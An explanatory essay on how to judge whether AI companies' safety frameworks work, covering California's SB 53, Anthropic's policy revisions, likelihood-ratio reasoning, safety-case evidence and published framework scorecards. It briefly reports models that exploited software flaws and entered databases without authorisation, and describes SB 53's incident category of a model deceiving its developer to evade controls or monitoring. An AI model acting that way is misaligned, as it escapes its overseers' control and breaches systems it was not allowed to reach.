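# How to tell whether an AI safety framework works

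## What a safety framework is supposed to do

A safety framework is a written policy in which an AI company sets out which dangers it tests its models for, what test results will trigger action, and what that action will be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that proposed the idea in 2023. Most of these policies cover the same few dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The aim is to catch such dangers early enough to act, but a company can fail to do so even with a careful, complete-looking policy.

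A hazard is a condition that can lead to serious harm. For example, a model that can coach an amateur through making a pathogen is a hazard as soon as its training ends, even if no one has asked it for help. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger protection or a halt. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A safeguard is a measure that reduces a hazard, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering what users send it. Eleven of the twelve companies also commit to protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

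A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, nuclear operators have written them since the industry began, and amusement parks now write them too. A risk report is similar in form, but a company issues it periodically and covers its models together. Anthropic published the first one under its current policy in February 2026. It is more than a hundred pages long and assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's systems pose, given what they can do and what protections are in place.

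An audit checks what an organisation does against stated criteria, which are often the organisation's own rules. For example, an early draft of California's AI law would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Certification adds a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. One example is the type certificate that the US Federal Aviation Administration issues for a new aircraft design.

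### From voluntary policies to law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Nineteen months after the summit, METR could find only twelve published policies.

California then made the practice a legal requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened an expert group to advise on a replacement. The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies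 to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten topics. These include how the company defines its thresholds, what it does when a model may have crossed one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

That part of the statute requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic. Legislators set no capability threshold of their own and no minimum strength for safeguards, so a company that wrote a lax framework and followed it would seem to satisfy the requirement.

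The act also requires disclosure. When a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, though the act exempts statements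 that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Legislators dropped or weakened some of the stronger checks before passing the act. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that earlier proposals included mandatory third-party audits but the final act does not. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and replaced public disclosure of assessments of models in internal use with confidential summaries for the state.

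In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after the act passed, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the overall design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies keep the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues think the case for gathering evidence is stronger now that models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorisation. But they conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

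Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite of its earlier policy, took effect on 24 February. It has a chapter on periodic Risk Reports, with rules for outside review, and another on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals for its safety work. Notes on the AI Safety Levels, the graded sets of protections that were central to earlier versions, are now in an appendix. In April Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board, to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but cautions that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

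### The chain from hazard to decision

For a framework to prevent a harm, people at the company have to take six steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. METR's comparison shows roughly how many companies had written something down for each step, though its headings don't match the six steps exactly. METR counted what the texts contained in December 2025, not what anyone did.

| Link | What has to happen | Companies with a matching provision, of 12 |
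|---|---|---|
| Name the hazard | Staff identify the route by which a model could cause serious harm | Threats covered: 12 |
| Measure it | Testers look hard enough to find the ability if it is there | Eliciting full capability: 7; timing of tests: 9 |
| Trigger at the right level | The line lies below the point of real danger, and somebody notices when a model crosses it | Capability thresholds: 9 |
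| Apply safeguards that suffice | The protections work against people who are trying to get round them | Deployment safeguards: 12; security of weights: 11 |
| Change the decision | Managers delay, restrict or stop something they would otherwise have done | Halting deployment: 9; halting development: 8 |
| Keep to it | The company holds to the rule under pressure and for later models | Accountability: 12 |

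Every company described safeguards and some form of accountability. Fewer made the more demanding commitments to draw out a model's full abilities in testing or to stop development if protections fell short.

The framework works only if all six links hold, so small weaknesses in each can add up to a large chance of failure. Suppose each link has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The 90 percent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A single weak link can also make the framework fail most of the time. If five links were perfect but testers found the dangerous ability only one time in five, the framework would work only one time in five.

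Failures in the early links are also harder to notice. A broken safeguard may leave traces, such as an answer the model should have refused to give. But if nobody has identified a hazard, nobody tests for it, so no test result can later reveal the problem.

### One hazard through the chain

Take a model that may help a novice make a biological weapon, and a company whose records are all in order.

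The company first has to name the danger, and its choice of which users to consider affects what it counts as dangerous. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices and known threats. Microsoft's equivalent level also covers meaningful help to a person with doctoral training who is developing a new threat. The difference matters because a model can help some users before it can help others. OpenAI found that two of its earlier models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could help experts plan the production of known biological threats, and rated both models "medium". A company whose threat model covered only novices could have tested the same models and accurately reported that it found nothing relevant to its policy. A company can also leave out specialised biological design tools. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, acknowledges in its framework that there is less prior research on evaluating them.

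The next step is to measure what the model can do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. It also tested whether the model could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. Each method can underestimate the model's abilities. Testers may use a version of the model that refuses to try, get poor answers because they prompt it badly, or recruit too few volunteers to distinguish a real effect from chance. Good written answers may also be weak evidence of how well the model can help with laboratory work. A test report can accurately describe what the testers did and still have any of these problems.

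Whether a result triggers anything depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these are useful because if a company compared each model only with the one before, each increase could look too small to cross the threshold even as the total grew. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" also leave room for judgement, and the people making that judgement may have a release date in view. OpenAI, for example, described an unprotected version of its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

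Suppose the company does decide that the model has crossed the threshold, and adds a filter. The filter blocks nearly every dangerous request in the company's test set, and the company reports that figure in its safety case. A determined user might still break a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions that weren't in the test set. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter. The figure is correct, but the company has no evidence that a filter that blocks its test requests would also stop a person who is trying to misuse the model.

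The finding must also change a decision. If a safety team completes its assessment after executives have settled the launch date, the assessment becomes a formality. SB 53 would not prevent this. It lets a developer publish its summary of risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the release, so outsiders may first read about a problem on the day the public gets the model.

Last, the company has to keep to what it decided. It might instead ship a retrained version without repeating the tests, or revise the policy. Revising the policy is legal in California if the company publishes the change and its reasons in time, and a company may do it in good faith. Observers disagreed about Anthropic's move to version 3.0 of its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions,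 and described flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both positions are defensible, since a promise the company would have abandoned under pressure protected no one, but the people who relied on it could not have known that. Because the company writes the rule, applies it and can rewrite it, outsiders can tell whether it will keep the rule only when it has a strong reason to break it.

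### Compliance and effectiveness

The company in that example never had to break its own rules. Compliance means doing what the framework requires. An inspector can check from records whether the tests took place before release, whether the right person signed, and whether the company published the revision within 30 days. Effectiveness is the reduction in harm, or in missed hazards, compared with what would have happened without the framework. If H₀ is the expected harm without the framework and H₁ is the expected harm with it, effectiveness is H₀ − H₁. Records don't contain H₀, so an inspector can't measure effectiveness from them alone.

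Complying with a safety framework is different from preventing harm, and easier to check. A company may comply perfectly with a policy that tests for the wrong thing. Another may miss its own reporting deadline, which is a breach, and still withdraw a dangerous model because an engineer raised the alarm. Compliance is worth checking too, because even a good rule prevents nothing if nobody follows it.

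Counting disasters will not show whether a framework works against biological weapons. Biological attacks are rare, so people should expect a year without one whether the framework works, the framework does nothing, or the model was never dangerous. Near misses would be more informative, but few will be reported under SB 53. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. None of the four would cover a novice who got halfway to a weapon with a model's help and then gave up.

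### How safety work can reassure without informing

Research on auditing and on safety in older industries gives reasons to doubt that the people who run a framework will notice if it fails while every document is in order.

In the 1990s, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America after the early 1980s, when checks once applied to financial accounts spread to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. His book *The Audit Society* traced the growth to political demands for accountability and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. An auditor can rarely inspect the work itself in any depth, and so inspects the organisation's system for controlling the work. The organisation knows this and arranges its activity to leave a trail the auditor can follow. The auditor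 may then give a clean opinion about the trail rather than the work. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects Power's suspicion that audits reassure people partly because of the ritual itself.

Critics asked how such effects persist and change over time. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers with a later model in which the audit trail shapes the organisation that produces it. This is a theory of how organisations behave and does not establish how often audits miss problems. Power's argument is better read as a reason to investigate whether auditing fails than as proof that it does.

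In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, the safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for cases in which a safety activity provides assurance that the facts do not warrant ("probative" means tending to prove something). They find it both in accidents examined with hindsight and in everyday safety work. The people involved may be sincerely reassured by an activity that could not have revealed a problem.

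Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is dangerous, and it runs a test that 95 percent of safe models pass. If 90 percent of dangerous models also pass, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19 percent, and the company has learned almost nothing. If only 20 percent of dangerous models pass, the same result lowers the estimate to 5 percent. The test reports could look identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the company needs to know how often dangerous models pass, and it cannot find that out by running the test on models whose true state it does not know.

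Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that "safety work", the activity organisations undertake in the name of safety, is primarily a performance and only partly a means to an end. It may help to prevent injuries, which they call the "safety of work", but it also has other purposes. On this view, a risk assessment can help a company satisfy a regulator or proceed with a project without making anyone safer. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed something similar among practitioners. Safety professionals concentrated on administrative and demonstrative tasks, often could not name an objective for what they were doing, and saw line managers' goals take priority over their advice.

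It is uncertain how far this applies to AI companies. Their safety staff run technical experiments on the product itself, which is closer to engineering than to the paperwork that dominates much workplace safety, and an uplift trial can at least in principle produce an unwelcome result. But the staff face similar pressures when there is a launch to approve and a policy requires a document before it can go ahead. AI companies also can't rely on other industries for a settled answer about which checks work. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) notes that comparatively little research has examined how well safety audits perform, even in industries that have depended on them for decades.

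## What evidence separates a working framework from paperwork

A company may offer evidence that its safety framework works, such as a signed safety case, test results or years without a disaster. A reader can judge each piece of evidence by comparing the chance of seeing it if the framework works with the chance of seeing it if the framework is only paperwork. The first chance divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Evidence favours the framework if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and should change nobody's mind if the ratio is exactly 1.

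The ratio also determines how far opinion should move, because it multiplies the odds. For example, someone who gives the framework even odds of working and then sees evidence with a ratio of 4 should put the odds at 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance. The probative blindness that Rae and Alexander describe occurs when a safety activity reassures people even though its ratio is close to 1.

### Quiet releases and known hazards

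A framework's detection rate, also called its sensitivity, is the share of hazardous releases that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless releases that it flags. Both matter, because a company could achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging every release, but its flags would then carry no information. If a framework flags 80 percent of hazardous releases and 20 percent of harmless ones, a flag is four times as likely on a hazardous release as on a harmless one.

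Suppose, using invented numbers, that one release in ten carries a serious hazard. A working framework flags 80 percent of these hazards, while a paperwork framework, under which staff fill in the forms without looking hard, flags 10 percent. Suppose also that neither raises false alarms. The chance that a release gets a flag is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, under the working framework and 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, under the paperwork framework. The chances of no flag are 0.92 and 0.99, so the likelihood ratio of working to paperwork for a release with no flag is 0.92/0.99, or about 0.93.

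Suppose an outsider already knows that a release carries a serious hazard and waits to see whether the company's staff find it. The staff find it with probability 0.8 under a working framework and 0.1 under a paperwork framework, so finding it is eight times as likely if the framework works.

| What the outsider sees | Chance if the framework works | Chance if it is paperwork | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it works, starting from 50% |
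|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release with no flag | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Ten releases in a row with no flag | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 32% |
| It catches a hazard known to be present | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| It misses a hazard known to be present | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |

A quiet release is weak evidence because nine times out of ten there was no hazard to find, and a working framework and a paperwork one then give the same result. Ten quiet releases in a row count against the framework, since on average one of them should have carried a hazard. If only one release in a thousand were hazardous, ten quiet releases would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way. So a company can't show that its framework works by pointing out that it has never had to use it. Testers can get much better evidence by planting a fault themselves, because they then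 know a hazard is present.

False alarms make flags less informative too. Suppose that both frameworks also flag 10 percent of harmless releases. The working framework then flags 17 percent of all releases and the paperwork framework flags 10 percent, so a flag is only 1.7 times as likely under the working framework unless somebody checks whether the hazard was real. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 research review by an international group of experts, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of these cases were false alarms. The safeguards still make them better evidence than a flag alone, because a company that treated its framework as paperwork would have less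 reason to add extra protection.

The ratio of 8 compares two extremes, and a real framework may lie between them. A small trial can therefore show that a framework is more than paperwork without showing that it is good enough. Suppose a framework catches eight of ten known hazards, and each catch is independent of the others. This result is more than 800,000 times as likely from a framework that catches 80 percent of hazards as from one that catches 10 percent. But it is only about seven times as likely as from a framework that catches half, and a framework that misses half of all serious hazards might still be unacceptable.

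In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway examine how to test standards for software in aircraft, cars and other systems where a fault can kill. One strategy they discuss is to check a condition that a standard must meet to work, such as whether different assessors read the same requirement in the same way. They point out that this can reveal problems but can't show that the standard works, because the standard may fail some other condition that nobody thought of.

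Compliance checks on an AI company have the same limit. Suppose that every working framework leads staff to finish testing before release, and that 70 percent of paperwork frameworks do too. A complete set of test records is then only about 1.4 times as likely under a working framework as under a paperwork one (1/0.7). An incomplete set would prove that the framework is paperwork, because no working framework would produce one. Real cases are less certain, but an inspector who checks records is still more likely to find good evidence that a framework is failing than good evidence that it works.

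### What a record without accidents can show

Serious incidents are rare with or without a framework, so a short record without incidents is weak evidence that the framework works. A calculation shows how many incident-free releases it takes to provide meaningful evidence.

Let p be the chance that a release leads to a serious incident. Suppose that p is the same for every release and that releases are independent of each other. The chance that n releases in a row all pass without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

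(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the risk. If the true risk were higher than this bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

After thirty clean releases, the risk could still be as high as about 10 percent per release. To lower that upper bound to one in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 clean releases, or 300 years at ten releases a year.

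The bound also applies only to the risk that remains with the framework in place, not to how much the framework reduced that risk. Suppose the risk would be 3 percent per release without a framework and 1 percent with it. The chance of thirty clean releases is 40 percent without the framework and 74 percent with it, a ratio of less than 2. If both risks were a tenth as large, the ratio would be 1.06. At those lower risks, a framework that prevents two thirds of catastrophes would leave a company with almost the same record as having no framework.

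Both assumptions behind the rule also fail for AI models, usually in a way that makes a clean record weaker evidence. The first assumption is that the trials are independent, but a company often builds several releases from the same underlying model, and the same staff check them with the same tests. If thirty releases came from three underlying models, and a flaw in one release would affect every other release built from the same model, the company would have only three independent trials. The exact upper bound on the failure rate after three clean trials is 63 percent. Separately developed models may also share weaknesses, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so pooling records from different companies may help less than it seems.

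The second assumption is that the risk stays constant from one model to the next. If it changes, the record of earlier models doesn't reveal the risk from the next one. Twenty-nine models that were too weak to help anyone make a weapon would have caused no weapons incident under any framework. If the thirtieth is the first that could help, the relevant record contains only that release, and one release without an incident is compatible with a risk of up to 95 percent. Developers could also make later models safer, and the old record would then overstate the risk.

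A one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe per release may be far too high if the incident could kill millions of people. No company will make thousands of comparable releases before its models change, so a record without incidents can't show that the risk is lower than that. The first incident would be highly informative, but the framework would already have failed to prevent it.

Even aviation, which has far more experience, has trouble with this kind of evidence. In the slides *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby observes that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, seems to work, since flaws in the software's implementation had caused no incidents. But Rushby adds that "we don't really know why" it works, which makes it hard to predict what will happen as aircraft become more autonomous and share more systems with the ground.

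Graydon and Holloway find the argument from aviation's safety record unconvincing. Careful developers might both follow the standard and write safe software, without the first causing the second. Several participants in the workshop that led to their paper thought the best teams would still produce acceptably safe software without the standards. Companies have also used different versions of the standards over the years, and some assessors may have been lenient, so it isn't clear which practice accounts for the safety record. And a standard that suited older systems might suit newer ones less well. These objections all apply to AI companies, which revise their frameworks often and whose products change faster than aircraft do.

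### How good the evidence is for safety cases

Safety cases have been in use for decades, but the evidence about them is weaker than one might expect. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed their use in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. These industries adopted safety cases because writing the safety reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit, not because studies had shown that safety cases worked. Major accidents often prompted the change.

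The accident records that Sujan and colleagues discuss don't clearly show whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain requires operators of sites with major chemical hazards to prepare safety cases, and a review of those rules found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. This is only weak evidence against the rules, because major accidents are so rare that the review might well have found no direct evidence even if the rules worked. On the railways, serious train accidents per mile kept falling after Britain introduced safety cases in 1994. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to continue the trend, but the decline had started earlier, and the government was privatising the railways at the same time. Regulators who certify aircraft don't require safety cases, and aircraft accident rates are extremely low.

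A study of the oil and gas industry in Australia and New Zealand provides some evidence on the other side. It found shortcomings in how companies carried out safety cases, but suggested that the industry still accepted them as the most effective approach. This is evidence of what people in the industry believe, and they might believe it even if safety cases don't prevent accidents.

*Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), a study for NASA, identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases. An assurance case is a broader form of safety case that can also argue for other properties, such as security. The claims include that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, make responsibilities clearer, and offer a more efficient route to certification. The study relied on published literature, little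 of which was systematic empirical work, and on interviews in which people described their own experience.

Interviews with engineers who have written assurance cases can show how they think the method helps, but they are weak evidence that it reduces harm. An engineer who has spent months on an assurance case is probably about as likely to praise it if it only gave a feeling of control as if it uncovered real problems. An interview would be stronger evidence if the engineer could name a hazard that the team found while writing the case and that earlier checks had missed.

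Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warn in *Safety Cases* that without trustworthy evidence of this kind, the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so the warning comes from within the field. They describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak, but stress that this does not show that safety cases have no benefit. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and few organisations will pay to do the same safety work twice to compare the results.

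Habli and colleagues also argue that it makes little sense to test whether safety cases have any effect at all, which is the usual scientific approach. A safety case costs money that a company could have spent on other safety work, and it affects how engineers see their system, so it almost certainly has some effect, possibly a harmful one. They recommend that researchers write down at least two rival accounts of how safety cases affect behaviour, including an unfavourable one, and then look for observations that fit one account better than the other. On this view, a good study shifts confidence between the rival accounts, which amounts to applying the likelihood-ratio test without calculating a ratio.

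Habli and colleagues sketch an example study of aircraft software. Researchers would compare a structured safety case with two alternatives, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. They would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether each approach improved engineers' understanding and control of how software failures could endanger the aircraft. Then they would count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar system such as wheel brakes, but reduce accidents for a new one such as an aircraft that taxis by itself. They admit the study would be expensive and aren't sure industry would pay for it.

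The first half of this design would suit AI companies better than the second. Researchers could observe within months whether writing a safety case led staff to find hazards they had missed, but five years is a long time to wait when a company may replace its model several times a year. The results might also depend on how the company writes the case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), a later paper by one of the three York researchers, lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and paperwork exercises among the weaknesses of current practice, and proposes a method in which developers look for ways their system may not be safe.

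### The evidence for AI company frameworks

There is even less evidence for AI company frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice "remains limited", and that the effectiveness of company safety frameworks in particular is uncertain. Outsiders had rarely assessed whether companies even comply with their frameworks. Most frameworks were recent, companies published little about how they applied them, and there were no standardised external audits. According to the report, it was also too early to assess in detail how new laws such as California's would affect risk.

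Some of the gaps they describe would make it hard to measure effectiveness even with more time. Without systematic incident reporting, nobody knows how often harm occurs or nearly occurs. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, AI companies typically don't set numerical limits on risk, so there is often no figure to judge a framework against. There is also no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's decision that the risk is acceptable. The clearest evidence about companies' behaviour is discouraging but indirect. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

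The experts also caution against relying too heavily on tests that find no faults. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, often misses faults, particularly when the testers have limited access or resources. Results can also depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use.

### Acting before the outcomes are known

One objection to requiring such evidence is that nobody should wait for it. Collecting outcome data on catastrophes means waiting for catastrophes to happen. A company or government can't reasonably refuse to adopt a framework that might prevent a pandemic until someone has compared the number of pandemics with and without it. Waiting has a downside even when nothing goes wrong, because models improve from month to month while major legislation typically takes years.

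This objection is right about the decision to adopt a framework, because people often have to act on a plausible mechanism and indirect evidence. Habli and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with face coverings during the Covid pandemic. They cite the view that judging whether masks work requires careful interpretation as well as systematic studies. A precaution with only a modest chance of working can be worth taking if the burden is small and the harm it might prevent is large.

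A framework that doesn't work may do more harm than wasting staff time. If managers would have released a model anyway, a useless framework changes little. But if they were uneasy and would have held the model back, a reassuring safety case could lead them to release it, and the framework would then have increased the risk. Documents may also take money and attention away from better protection. Habli and colleagues warn that industry could make its safety-case practice worse by adopting new methods without evidence that they work. How much the precautionary argument supports a framework therefore depends partly on what the company would do without one, which outsiders seldom know.

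The urgency of AI safety is a reason to adopt a framework before anyone can count the harms it prevents, but it doesn't make weak evidence strong. It is also a reason to look for evidence that doesn't require harm to occur first. Researchers can test whether staff catch hazards that the researchers already know about, or compare what two independent reviewers find to estimate what both missed. They can also draw on controlled studies of audits in other industries, which provide the comparison that a single company's record lacks.

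Each of these methods requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as success. Graydon and Holloway found that standards for critical software rarely contain testable claims about their own effects, and they suggest that standards committees define what it would mean for a standard to work. An AI company could do the same for its process. For example, it could state that the process should catch at least 80 percent of a set of serious hazards chosen by outsiders, and say what it will change if the process catches fewer.

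## Scoring the written framework

Few outsiders can watch a company apply its safety framework, but anyone can read it. Several groups have therefore graded the text. They choose criteria, decide how much each one counts, score each company's framework and combine the scores. Others similarly grade the reports in which companies describe their tests.

### From a sentence to a score

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has published one of these exercises in unusual detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal, co-written by three of the six researchers, that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth 25 percent of the score: risk identification,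 risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (safeguards and security), and governance (who makes decisions and who oversees them).

Each judgement is a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A company gets 0 if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 if it covers the subject moderately but leaves important gaps, and 100 if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

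One criterion is whether the framework defines a risk tolerance, the maximum risk the company is willing to accept, for every kind of risk it covers. A description in words is enough, such as a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage or a scenario the company will not allow. Meta scored 75 percent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. xAI scored 50 percent because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. OpenAI scored 50 percent; Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic scored 25 percent; and NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere scored 10 percent.

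Meta's result shows how these judgements become a total. Two stricter criteria require a risk tolerance with probabilities attached and one expressed entirely in numbers. Meta scored 10 and 0 on them, which, averaged with its 75 on the less strict criterion, gives about 28 percent. That average counts for 80 percent of the mark for setting a tolerance. The other 20 percent depends on how the company chose its tolerance, and Meta scored 0 there, so its mark is about 22 percent. This mark counts for 35 percent of the analysis group, in which Meta scored 27 percent overall. Meta's total is 21 percent, the average of its four group scores of 23, 27, 20 and 15 percent.

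The first criterion therefore determines only about 2.3 percent of the total (⅓ × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25), but it can still affect the ranking. Google DeepMind finished with 20 percent, just behind Meta. If the graders had given Google DeepMind 50 percent on this criterion instead of 10, its total would have risen by about 0.9 points and it would have finished ahead of Meta.

### What the twelve companies scored

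Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But none scored above 10 percent for a process to find unknown kinds of risk before release, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to bypass them.

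Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. In risk analysis, it would score only 39 percent. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can copy governance from older industries, but nobody may yet know how to do some of the risk analysis.

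The 54 percent figure is evidence that companies could write stronger frameworks, but weaker evidence that they could carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers. Those companies may have found good practices that the leaders could adopt. They may also be under less pressure to act on their promises, which would make it easier to publish ambitious ones.

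### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas. Its sources included public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts graded the areas they knew best and could weight the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

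Anthropic came first with a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. OpenAI averaged 2.28 on a scale where 2.3 is a C+, and the institute gives its grade as C in the results table and C+ in the text. The difference matters little, but it shows that letter grades can exaggerate small gaps.

Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition, in winter 2025, to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek also received lower grades. Some of these changes may not reflect what the companies did, because the institute added indicators for serious safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI also, for the first time, failed to return the survey.

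Frameworks are one of the six areas the index grades, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−. Four of the nine companies had published no framework, yet two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a D− instead of an F, partly because they had dedicated safety teams. The reviewers mainly criticized the leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause. They also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the index covered.

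### Grading what companies disclose about tests

In its framework, a company promises to run tests, and in its model reports it describes the tests it ran. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to develop. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed at the time. Under STREAM, a report should include the details an outsider would need to judge a chemical or biological benchmark, such as the number of questions, how the testers prompted the model and how well human experts did.

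Of 23 criteria, at least one company fully met eight and at least partly met another eight. No company met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how it drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Disclosure varied between tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19.

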